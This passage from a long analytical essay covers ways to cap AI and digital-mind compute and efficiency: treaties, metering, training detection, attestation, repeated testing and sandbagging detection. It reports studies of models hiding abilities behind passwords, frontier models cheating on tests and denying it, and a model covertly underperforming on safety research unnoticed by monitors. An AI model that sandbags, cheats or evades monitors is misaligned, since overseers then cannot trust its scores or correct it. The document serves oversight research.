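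The two limits would affect a long-lived mind differently. If the limit on total compute counts everything the mind has ever computed, a mind running at the full 10^20 FLOP/s would reach it in about 116 days, while one running at 10^17 FLOP/s would take about 317 years.

The limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is loose by human standards. If Carlsmith is right that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to do what a brain does, the limit would allow enough computation for 100,000 brains. Aguirre estimated in a 2024 essay that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a human. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter for each token, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs much less, about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, to write seven tokens a second, the speed Aguirre assumes.

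Aguirre intends the caps to prevent runaway superintelligence, and concedes that they probably wouldn't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. He also accepts that better algorithms may make lower limits necessary, or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant. In a note he cites a study in which the compute needed for image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, he writes, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". He would therefore add safety licences, and strict legal liability for developers of systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. Because these measures depend on what a system can do, a developer couldn't escape them by using a more efficient algorithm.

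### Treaties that restrict research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, would restrict algorithms as well as compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

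They give several reasons for restricting research. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year, inspectors must watch clusters a third as large each year, until ordinary home computers become dangerous. Progress can also jump, perhaps with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at that rate. Someone might also find an approach quite unlike current AI that needs far less compute. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this reasoning and again pairs limits on training with limits on research.

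Monitors would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to use only methods from an approved list, probably those that existed before the treaty. In a post explaining the thresholds, MIRI describes these limits as two gambles. One is that nobody can build a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the old methods. The other is that nobody can build one with an unmonitored run of less than 10^22 FLOP, even with methods discovered illegally. A commenter on the post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough, about 27 hours on one H100, and that no treaty could be enforced at that level.

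If Forethought is right that a hard limit on training would by itself slow algorithmic progress, there is less reason to restrict research too. But that slowdown is less reassuring against a sudden jump or a different approach to AI, where a compute limit protects least.

A research ban would be harder to apply to digital persons. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to ban, so governments could interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers. If most digital persons could do this work, the number of potential researchers would be far larger. Overseers who wanted to stop a digital person from improving its own algorithms would also have to restrict what it reads or thinks about.

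A treaty's definitions can also weaken it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do much of their training in 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Taken literally, this definition would exclude most of their computation. Aguirre's 2024 essay uses 16-bit operations as the standard and calls for conversion factors for other formats.

### A schedule for lowering a cap

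Suppose an overseer starts with Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP and wants the cap to allow the same ability every year. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, the cap after t years should be 10^27/g^t. The table shows the resulting caps for three of the efficiency growth rates in the evidence.

| Years from start | 1.6-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
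| 1 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2 | 3.9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10^23 |
| 5 | about 10^26 | 4 × 10^24 | 10^22 |

After five years, the highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. The next table shows the effect of choosing the wrong schedule. Each entry is the effective compute the cap allows after five years, divided by the amount the overseer intended.

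| Rate the schedule assumes | True rate 1.6 | True rate 3 | True rate 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1 | 23 | about 9,500 |
| 3 | 1/23 | 1 | about 410 |
| 10 | about 1/9,500 | about 1/410 | 1 |

If the overseer plans for 1.6-fold and the actual figure is 3-fold, a mind approved at 60 points on the earlier reference curve can reach about 74. If the actual figure is 10-fold, it can reach almost 100. Planning for too high a figure takes away ability that the overseer had judged safe. A mind held to the 3-fold schedule when the actual figure is 1.6-fold falls to about 46 points.

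The consequences are worse for a digital person if the same schedule applies to the rate at which it runs. Someone in the last example who chose to keep thinking as well as before would need 23 days to experience one day. An emulation that could not use the new methods would need 243 days, because the schedule assumes that everyone benefits from them. An overseer can raise a cap that proves too tight, though the person does not get the lost time back. The overseer may be unable to correct a cap that proves too loose if the mind has already escaped control.

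Scale-dependent innovations are another source of error. In the earlier invented example, an overseer who divided the cap by the measured tenfold gain would have reduced it by twice the necessary factor.

A falling cap also becomes harder to enforce. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. They could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. On the fastest schedule, a small group could therefore break the limit before inspectors noticed.

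### Limiting the search for better methods

An overseer could lower the cap more slowly if methods improved more slowly. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a measure that would slow that improvement. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job on their chips, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Companies would then limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, which includes experiments, data generation, training more capable models and any internal use of AI that supports these.

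In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They call the estimate rough. They also think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the time to set up something more durable.

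Cutting research compute from 64% to 15% leaves slightly less than a quarter of it. In Greenblatt's formula, that alone would slow software progress to about half its former pace. If AI systems do most of the research labour, the pace could fall to about a quarter, because the compute used to run them counts towards the same cap. Halving the pace would reduce growth from 3-fold a year to about 1.7-fold. After five years, the cap on the mind itself could be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^24. This would require every important developer to take part.

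This kind of limit leaves a finished mind free to use all its compute for other work. A digital person would not have to think more slowly, and a company could serve more customers with the chips it moved from research. But the limit does not restrain a mind that is already dangerous, and it does not cap total progress.

A limit on research also works better on a whole field than on one mind. A 15% limit on one mind's own research would hardly slow it if it could adopt methods that others publish.

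Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition of capabilities research. Companies can train on conversations with customers, for example, so the proposed disclosures show separately how much of the compute used to serve customers feeds back into training. For a digital person, the distinction between working and learning might disappear altogether. Someone who spends a day on a hard problem may learn a better way of solving the next one, and no log of chip use would show how much of that day's compute went to learning.

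*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project, suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. The government would measure the capabilities of the companies' models and adjust these minimums if progress was too fast. Under another option in the proposal, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The think tank IFP also proposed moving resources from risky automated research to other uses, but only after that research passed a set threshold.

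## What hardware records and program checks can detect

An overseer who plans to lower a cap as methods improve has to notice when the capped mind has improved. Before testing the mind, the overseer can check how much the machine running it computes, what kind of work the machine does, and which program it has loaded.

### Metering operations, power and memory

The simplest record is a count of operations. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes that companies begin with quarterly estimates of the FLOP their models use and eventually attach a cryptographically signed total to every output. The overseer would not need access to the model or its data, but would have to trust the chips that produce the count.

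A power meter on the supply cable does not depend on the chips' own reports, but the same energy reading can fit very different amounts of computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between about 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia A100 chips, depending mainly on the number format. In the worst case, a power reading alone could not rule out undeclared work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could do in the declared number format over the same period. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips perform some kinds of operation faster than others.) If the overseer could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the uncertainty would fall to about 6% of capacity. For a digital person, though, re-running the work could mean making a copy live through the same thoughts again.

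A memory meter records how much memory is in use. It could reveal a growing lookup table or a second mind running alongside the first, but not that a mind had replaced one procedure with another of the same length.

### A gain that leaves the meters unchanged

Even a perfect count measures how many operations the chips performed, not how many the task needed. The mind in the earlier example scores 60 points with 10^16 FLOP per problem. It might solve 100 problems a day, and then find the method that needs only a fifth of the computation.

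| What the mind does with the gain | Problems a day | FLOP a day | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 10^18 | 60 |
| Works less | 100 | 2 × 10^17 | 60 |
| Solves more problems | 500 | 10^18 | 60 |
| Thinks harder about each problem | 100 | 10^18 | 67 |

The total number of operations changes only if the mind works less. If it solves more problems, its output per operation rises fivefold, and an overseer could notice this by comparing Aguirre's signed totals with the amount of finished work. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists a similar record, the energy used for each answer, among possible tools for governing models in use. Output per operation can also rise for innocent reasons, such as a run of easy problems. If the mind thinks harder instead, only the quality of its answers would reveal the gain.

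The search for the new method may leave clearer traces. A mind that invents its own improvements has to try many variations, which means long periods of runs that differ only slightly. Retraining is also slow. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP takes 36 hours if the mind does nothing else, and seven and a half days if it uses a fifth of its budget. Logs that classify each job by purpose, like the audited disclosures Larsen and Dean propose for companies, would include this work if the labels were accurate.

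But a mind that copies a finished method from a published paper may need only a few minutes of unusual activity. Hardware records are therefore more likely to reveal a mind doing its own research than one adopting other people's methods, which is the faster way to improve.

### Recognising training

Research on detecting training has mainly aimed to help governments enforce rules on large models. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips save snapshots of a model's weights (its trained parameters) at random times. Inspectors would visit a sample of chips and check the snapshots against the developer's records of each training run. Shavit estimated that finding a run of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips within a month, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. Smaller runs take proportionally more inspections, so the number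 would have to grow as better methods let smaller runs produce equally capable models.

Newer methods use physical signs to detect training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sampled nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds absent from the classifier's training data. Training spread across several data-centre chips was easier to recognise, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. This matters here because a mind running at 10^17 FLOP/s would need about a hundred H100s.

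The classifier also raised false alarms on about 3% of the half-minute periods without training. At that rate, a chip that did only permitted work would set off nearly 90 alarms a day if the overseer judged each period separately. The method also depends on hardware that prevents tampering with the readings, and chipmakers have not yet built such hardware.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a chip's power draw with a probe clamped around its power cables instead of using the chip's own readings. On a single H200 chip, they distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models not used to train the classifier. Training is recognizable mainly when the model's parameters are updated, because memory speed limits this step and the chip draws less power. Updating only a small part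 of the model leaves a shorter trace. In the hardest test, which used disguised updates of this kind, detection rates ranged from 48% to 88%. Adding a rule to detect the update itself raised the rate to at least 98%.

A meter for a whole data centre is easier to install but records a much cruder signal. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for a cycle that repeats about once a second as thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. In simulations, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. They have not tried the method on a real data centre, and they point out that it detects a regular schedule rather than training as such.

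Training is a poor sign of enhancement in a mind that keeps learning. A digital person might update some parameters all day through ordinary learning, and an AI agent can improve without any training by rewriting its instructions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and use may stop being reliable even for ordinary AI models, as developers find more ways to improve them after training.

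Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of training. The overseer instead records the electrical signal of each approved kind of work and flags any signal that doesn't match. On one chip running a small model, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

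These results depend on careful recordings. When the check used a recording from a single day, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so the overseer needs recordings from several days. The overseer must also make sure nothing else runs during the recordings, and occasionally run some known training to confirm that the monitor still works.

An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The check flagged training runs that discarded every update, and so learned nothing, as reliably as real ones. When Kimpson left prompt reading, a permitted activity, out of the approved recordings, the check flagged all of it. A company can list what its chips are supposed to do, but nobody can list in advance every kind of thinking a person will do. Conversely, a better planning method running on the same network might produce the same signal as the old one.

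### Attestation, step by step

Program checks are more direct. They use a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows how to make two different files that give the same result. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure. For a capped mind, it would work as follows.

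1. The overseer tests and approves one version of the mind, and keeps a hash of its program and stored state.
2. When the machine starts, a protected region of the processor, which even the operating system cannot alter, hashes whatever it loads.
3. The overseer sends the machine a new random number.
4. The processor signs the hash and the random number together, using a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.
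5. The overseer checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the new one, and compares the hash with the approved version.

If everything matches, the machine started with the approved version. The overseer can tie this record to evidence of what the mind can do. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a protected processor signs a statement linking a model's hash to its test result, and later blocks the model from running under that result if the hash has changed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing hashes to confirm that a developer trained, tested and released the same model. The paper describes the technology as close to ready, but says it is unclear whether existing AI chips are secure enough.

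Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more doubtful about chip security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD security features in 2024 alone, and that fixing some flaws could require replacing millions of chips. They therefore recommend combining chip security with outside sensors and people who can report violations.

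*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) emphasises that attestation also establishes only which code is running, not whether the code is harmless. *RFC 9334*, the general attestation standard that Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues wrote for the internet's engineering body, deliberately leaves open what a machine has to prove. The overseer must decide which versions to approve.

### Telling learning from enhancement

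*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes its model once at startup and reuses that hash for every answer. This works because the model's weights never change. But when a mind keeps learning, "the deployed mind is no longer the artefact that was attested" (*Governable Individuals*, 2026).

If the hash covers everything the mind has stored, a single new memory makes the check fail. The hash also does not show how much has changed, because altering one bit of a file changes its hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole file. The overseer could hash the mind in separate blocks to see which ones changed, but would still have to decide which changes matter. Suppose a mind makes 100 lasting changes a day, and one a year is an important enhancement. A reviewer who judged 99% of changes correctly would wrongly flag about 365 ordinary ones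 each year, and might still miss the enhancement.

A clear dividing line would make the reviewer's job easier. The table applies three possible lines to three changes.

| Change | Program or memories | Size | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a language | Memories | Large | Lessons and conversation |
| Adopting a memory technique | Memories | Small | A book, or practice |
| Replacing the planning procedure | Program, or a stored skill | Often small | The mind's own edit, or published work |

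An overseer would presumably allow the language but review the planning procedure, because a mind plans in nearly everything it does. The memory technique is harder to classify. Faloon's technique helped only with digits, but a technique for remembering anything he read would have been a much greater enhancement.

Separating the program from the memories works for some designs. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) divides an AI agent into a frozen language model and the changeable text and code around it. But an agent can improve a great deal through the changeable part. In *Prime Agent* (2026), the agent stores procedures as "skills" alongside its remembered facts, and improves while its weights stay fixed. If its planning procedure were one of these skills, an overseer who hashed only the model wouldn't detect that the procedure had been replaced. Counting skills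 as part of the program would fix this, but the overseer's check would then also flag the memory technique. In a brain or a network that keeps learning, the same connections hold both facts and skills, so there are no separate files to hash.

For an emulation, the overseer could hash the software that simulates the neurons and let the strengths of their connections change freely. This would detect a switch from the electrical model of neurons to the simpler and much faster firing model, but not a better way of planning that the emulation had learned by practice, as people do.

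Ranking changes by size puts them in nearly the wrong order. Learning a language means storing thousands of words and rules, while a better planning procedure might differ from the old one by only a few lines of code, as the slow and fast Fibonacci programs do. A limit on the size of changes would therefore block language learning before it blocked the better planning procedure.

The source of a change is more informative. The overseer could allow whatever a mind learns from ordinary experience, and review direct edits to its code and anything that others install. This rule would allow what the language student learned and flag a planning procedure that arrived as code. But reading is also ordinary experience, and people learn memory techniques and planning methods from books. The source can also become harder to trace as information changes form. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives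 the example of an agent that stores something as harmless data, turns it into a general rule, and acts on the rule days later. The survey recommends keeping a record of the information's origin attached to it through every step. Prime Agent already records what prompted each change to its stored state and what the change was for, and it can restore earlier versions.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws the line at changes to the mechanism that governs future learning. This standard would allow the language and catch a new learning rule, which might be the most powerful enhancement. It would miss a new planning procedure that left the learning rule unchanged.

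None of these lines sorts all three cases correctly, so a program check is better used to prompt further investigation than to reach a verdict. An overseer could attest the parts that should rarely change, such as the simulation software and the learning rule, and require approval before anyone alters them. For everything else, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests a workable rule. It accepts that many changes from learning don't affect what an agent is permitted to do, and calls for a new review when a change affects something that earlier evidence relied on. For a capped mind, that evidence would be its test scores, so a new planning procedure would be a reason to repeat the tests.

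### What monitoring reveals about a person's thoughts

For a company's language model, these records mainly put trade secrets at risk, but for a digital person they could expose private thoughts. A slow power meter reveals the least. The data-centre method needs only two readings a second, which might show when the person was resting or thinking hard, but little about what they were thinking. The chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari used contain no weights or data.

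Faster measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a network's weights and reconstruct users' text. Their own probe took ten million readings a second, but their classifier worked almost as well with about 39,000, which is 256 times fewer. An overseer could therefore collect far less data, although even that lower rate might reveal something private.

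A memory's contents can't be read from its hash, but someone who guesses the contents of a short memory can hash the guess and check for a match, unless the system mixes in a secret random number before hashing. Hashing a mind in blocks also shows which parts changed and when. Records of the source of each change are more intrusive, since they list what a person read or heard and what they learned from it.

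A full snapshot exposes everything in a system, so in Shavit's scheme the developer protects its secrets by keeping the snapshots and giving inspectors hashes of them. But someone else could run a snapshot of a digital person as a copy, so whoever keeps it has great power over that person. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can leak sensitive information and concentrate power even when it concerns only companies and states. They suggest that both sides examine the monitoring devices and strictly limit the data that leaves them.

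Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it, could prevent some of this exposure. A digital person could give the overseer hashes of yesterday's state and today's, and prove that the simulation software was the same in both. In principle, they could also prove that the approved learning rule had turned yesterday's memories into today's, while keeping the experiences secret.

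Such proofs take a lot of computation. In 2023, Shavit judged cryptographic proofs too inefficient for checking the largest training runs. A capped mind would have to use part of its compute budget to produce them or receive extra compute for the purpose. Running the overseer's check inside a protected region of the processor and releasing only the answer takes less computation, but both sides would have to trust the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how this method could confirm particular facts about a company's work without exposing its code or data.

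A zero-knowledge proof reveals the statement it proves, so the overseer would still know that the person had learned something, and roughly when. It doesn't hide the power readings either. The proof covers only the computation it describes, so the overseer would need meters to look for anything else. The statement must be a precise rule, such as "no part of the simulation software changed." Proving that "this was ordinary learning" would first require an exact definition of ordinary learning.

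## What repeated tests of ability can detect

Hardware records and program checks can both miss a better way of thinking. To detect one, an overseer has to retest the mind while measuring how much computation it uses, and compare the result with what the approved version could do.

### Estimating efficiency from scores

The overseer first needs a reference curve showing how the approved version's score rises with compute. In the earlier example, that version scores 60 points with 10^16 FLOP per problem, and each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points. Suppose the mind takes an equally hard test a year later and scores 67 with a metered 10^16 FLOP per problem. The approved version would need about 5 × 10^16 FLOP per problem to score 67, or five times as much, so the mind's compute-equivalent gain is about 5.

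This calculation only works if the curve extends above the cap, because the approved version cannot score 67 within the cap. The overseer can extend the curve by extrapolating or by giving the mind extra compute for the first round of tests. Alternatively, the overseer can cut the budget in the later test until the score falls back to 60, which happens at 2 × 10^15 FLOP. This also gives a gain of 5 and requires no compute above the cap, but it underestimates methods that help more at larger budgets.

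Measuring the curve requires testing the person, or a copy, at several compute budgets per problem. For an emulation, a smaller budget means less time to think, as in a strictly timed exam. Larger budgets take up more of the person's life. A mind that can solve 100 problems a day at 10^16 FLOP each can solve only ten a day at 10^17, so a few hundred problems at the higher budget would take weeks. A copy on borrowed hardware could take the tests instead, but the copy is also a person, and someone must decide what happens to it afterwards.

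### How many questions it takes

Scores rise slowly with computation, so a small error in a score becomes a large error in estimated efficiency. On the reference curve, doubling efficiency adds three points, so an error of one point changes the estimate by about 26%.

Measuring a language model's loss has the same problem. Suppose the reducible loss, the part above the minimum that no model can avoid, is proportional to C^(−0.05). Doubling efficiency then lowers it by only 3.4%, because 2^(−0.05) is 0.966. To calculate the efficiency gain, the overseer has to raise the ratio of the old reducible loss to the new one to the twentieth power, which turns a 1% error in reducible loss into a 22% error in efficiency.

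When each answer is simply right or wrong, chance adds more error. The number of questions needed in each of two rounds is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true pass rates in the two rounds. The factor 7.85 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). Telling a pass rate of 50% from one of 52% takes about 9,800 independent questions per round.

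The overseer needs fewer questions if both tests use the same ones, because then neither test can be harder than the other. If the mind newly solves 6% of the questions and newly fails 4%, about 2,000 questions are enough to detect the two-point rise. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of comparison to confirm gaps of at least ten points with only 100 questions.

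The table applies both methods to the reference curve, treating its points as percentages of questions solved. The last column assumes that the two rounds give different results on a fifth of the questions.

| Gain in efficiency | Change in score | New questions in each round | Same questions in both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (a year at the speedrun's rate) | 60 to 62 | about 9,000 | about 3,800 |
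| 2 | 60 to 63 | about 4,100 | about 1,700 |
| 5 | 60 to 67 | about 740 | about 320 |
| 10 | 60 to 70 | about 350 | about 155 |

At 100 problems a day, the mind needs about a week to finish a round of new questions large enough to detect a fivefold gain, and 41 days for one large enough to detect a doubling.

More frequent testing causes more false alarms. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, monthly tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one in a year. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the overseer needs about 75% more questions every month. The overseer should also compare each result with the approved version's score, not with last month's, because a mind that becomes 1.6 times as efficient each year gains less than 0.2 points a month, too little for any month-to-month comparison to detect.

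Combining many tests still leaves a wide margin of error. Epoch AI combines tests of AI models in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites an Epoch figure of 16.6 points a year for the leading models' gains, so the interval is about as wide as five months of progress.

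### Scores that mislead

Reusing questions makes a test more precise but also lets the mind practise. It may remember the answers, or become familiar with one type of puzzle, as people do in studies of memory training. New questions rule out remembered answers, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones. The best comparison is to give the new questions to a stored copy of the approved version as well. This means loading an old file for a language model, or waking an earlier self for a digital person.

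Tests also become less useful over time. Questions leak, and a mind that already scores 98 out of 100 has little room to show a further gain. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that many AI benchmarks have become obsolete in this way. Switching to a harder test requires more runs of the approved version to produce a new reference curve.

Outside tools can make a mind look more efficient than it is. If it passes its problems to a larger model and scores 80, the calculation gives a 100-fold gain because it omits the larger model's computation. The overseer should therefore test the mind both with and without the tools it normally uses. Cheating can also raise scores. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for cheating by five leading models during cybersecurity tasks, it found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin,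 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

An overseer will miss some gains by testing the wrong skills. Practice raised Steve Faloon's memory span for digits more than tenfold but did not improve his span for letters. If a mind has 200 separate skills and only one improves, an overseer who tests a random 20 each quarter has only a 34% chance of testing that skill within a year. An improvement in how the mind learns should be easier to find, since it would raise scores on many tests. But a narrow skill that is dangerous by itself, such as designing a pathogen, needs its own regular test.

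### Whether a mind has changed

Quicker tests check for any change in a mind's answers, whether or not the mind has become more capable. Researchers developed these tests for customers who use language models over the internet and cannot see whether the provider has altered or replaced the model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares answers to a fixed set of prompts, with each prompt asked several times on two occasions. The test counts matching tokens, position by position, between pairs of answers. If the model is unchanged, answers from different occasions should match about as well as answers from the same one. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as reduced numerical precision. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave detectably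 different answers from the models Meta had released.

The test can also detect a change in a skill it does not cover. After the researchers trained a model on computer code, they could detect the difference in how it continued Wikipedia passages. An ability test on Wikipedia text might have shown no gain.

Later methods cost much less. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. This can reveal a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating 100 algebra questions, and the method detected changes slightly more accurately. But fewer than a quarter of the services the team surveyed publish these probabilities.

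*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model using only the text it outputs. The method finds prompts where two possible next tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model changes which one it outputs. In 23 days of monitoring, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One of these was a switch to an entirely different model, which the provider had recorded in its public log.

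Researchers have also tried to make the tests harder to evade and less prone to false alarms. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) disguise their test questions as ordinary use, so that a provider cannot recognise them and send them to the genuine model. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for harmless settings that slightly shift all of a model's answers, and looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to give.

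A positive result shows that something changed, but the mind could have become better, worse or just different. The overseer can turn Gao's method into a test of ability by comparing only whether each answer is correct. The method then loses much of its sensitivity, because two very different models can have the same pass rate.

A test this sensitive might flag every new memory, just as a hash of everything a digital person has stored might. It would also fail to detect that a mind had learned to produce exactly the same answers with a fifth of the operations. An overseer could still use it as a second check, alongside attestation, on parts of the mind that should stay fixed.

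### Checks for deliberate underperformance

A mind may also score below its real ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Taylor's team, from the UK AI Security Institute and two partners, tested how well people can detect hidden abilities in language models. One group trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the question contained a password. A second group tried to find those two. After 160 person-hours of reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity, the second group had classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

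Restoring the hidden ability was easier than finding out which models were hiding it. Training on one correct worked answer returned every sandbagging model to full performance, but it also improved some of the honest models, so it did not reliably identify the sandbaggers. The result is still useful because the overseer of a cap may care more about what a mind can do than whether it was hiding anything. But the training might give an honest mind an ability it did not have, and with a digital person, it would also mean altering someone's mind to check a test result. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than ones a model hides for its own reasons.

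*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a method that avoids retraining. Researchers measure one feature of a model's internal activity while it answers honestly, then set the feature to that level during the test. This recovered 94 to 101% of the missing performance in eleven models that had been trained to underperform. But the overseer needs examples of honest answers and some idea of what caused the underperformance, because the relevant feature depends on whether the cause was prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Research summarised in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) suggests that detectors based on internal activity also vary from model to model and often fail on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

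Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to two ordinary models. One falsely confessed on three of the questions, and the other on six.

Clinicians have a check for patients who pretend to have lost an ability. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 two-choice questions will get about 50 right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score below 40 less than 2% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small language models told to underperform. It did not work, because the models tended to favour one position in the list of options rather than avoid the right answers.

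Comparing a mind's performance on similar tasks is more promising. OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety research, so it gave the model matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the first description and 16% under the second. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem. OpenAI has no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and one of its researchers suggests that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse.

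On the reference curve, a six-point shortfall in a mind's test score would hide a fourfold gain in efficiency. An overseer could look for such a shortfall by comparing the mind's test results with its everyday work. If the work is consistently better than the scores predict, the tests probably understate the mind's ability.

### The dispute over perplexity

AI companies are arguing about whether one measurement can track the ability of their models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have reached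 a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

A limit based on perplexity would apply to the result of training rather than the computation used. A better algorithm would let a company under a compute cap build a stronger model, but under a perplexity limit it would bring the company to the limit sooner. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who for this reason considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute.

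OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Each company tests on its own code, so the figures can't be compared across companies.

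On 4 December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic that loss does not measure what models learn after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning. The table gives some of his figures for OpenAI's models, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them. The last column is Anthropic's own index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
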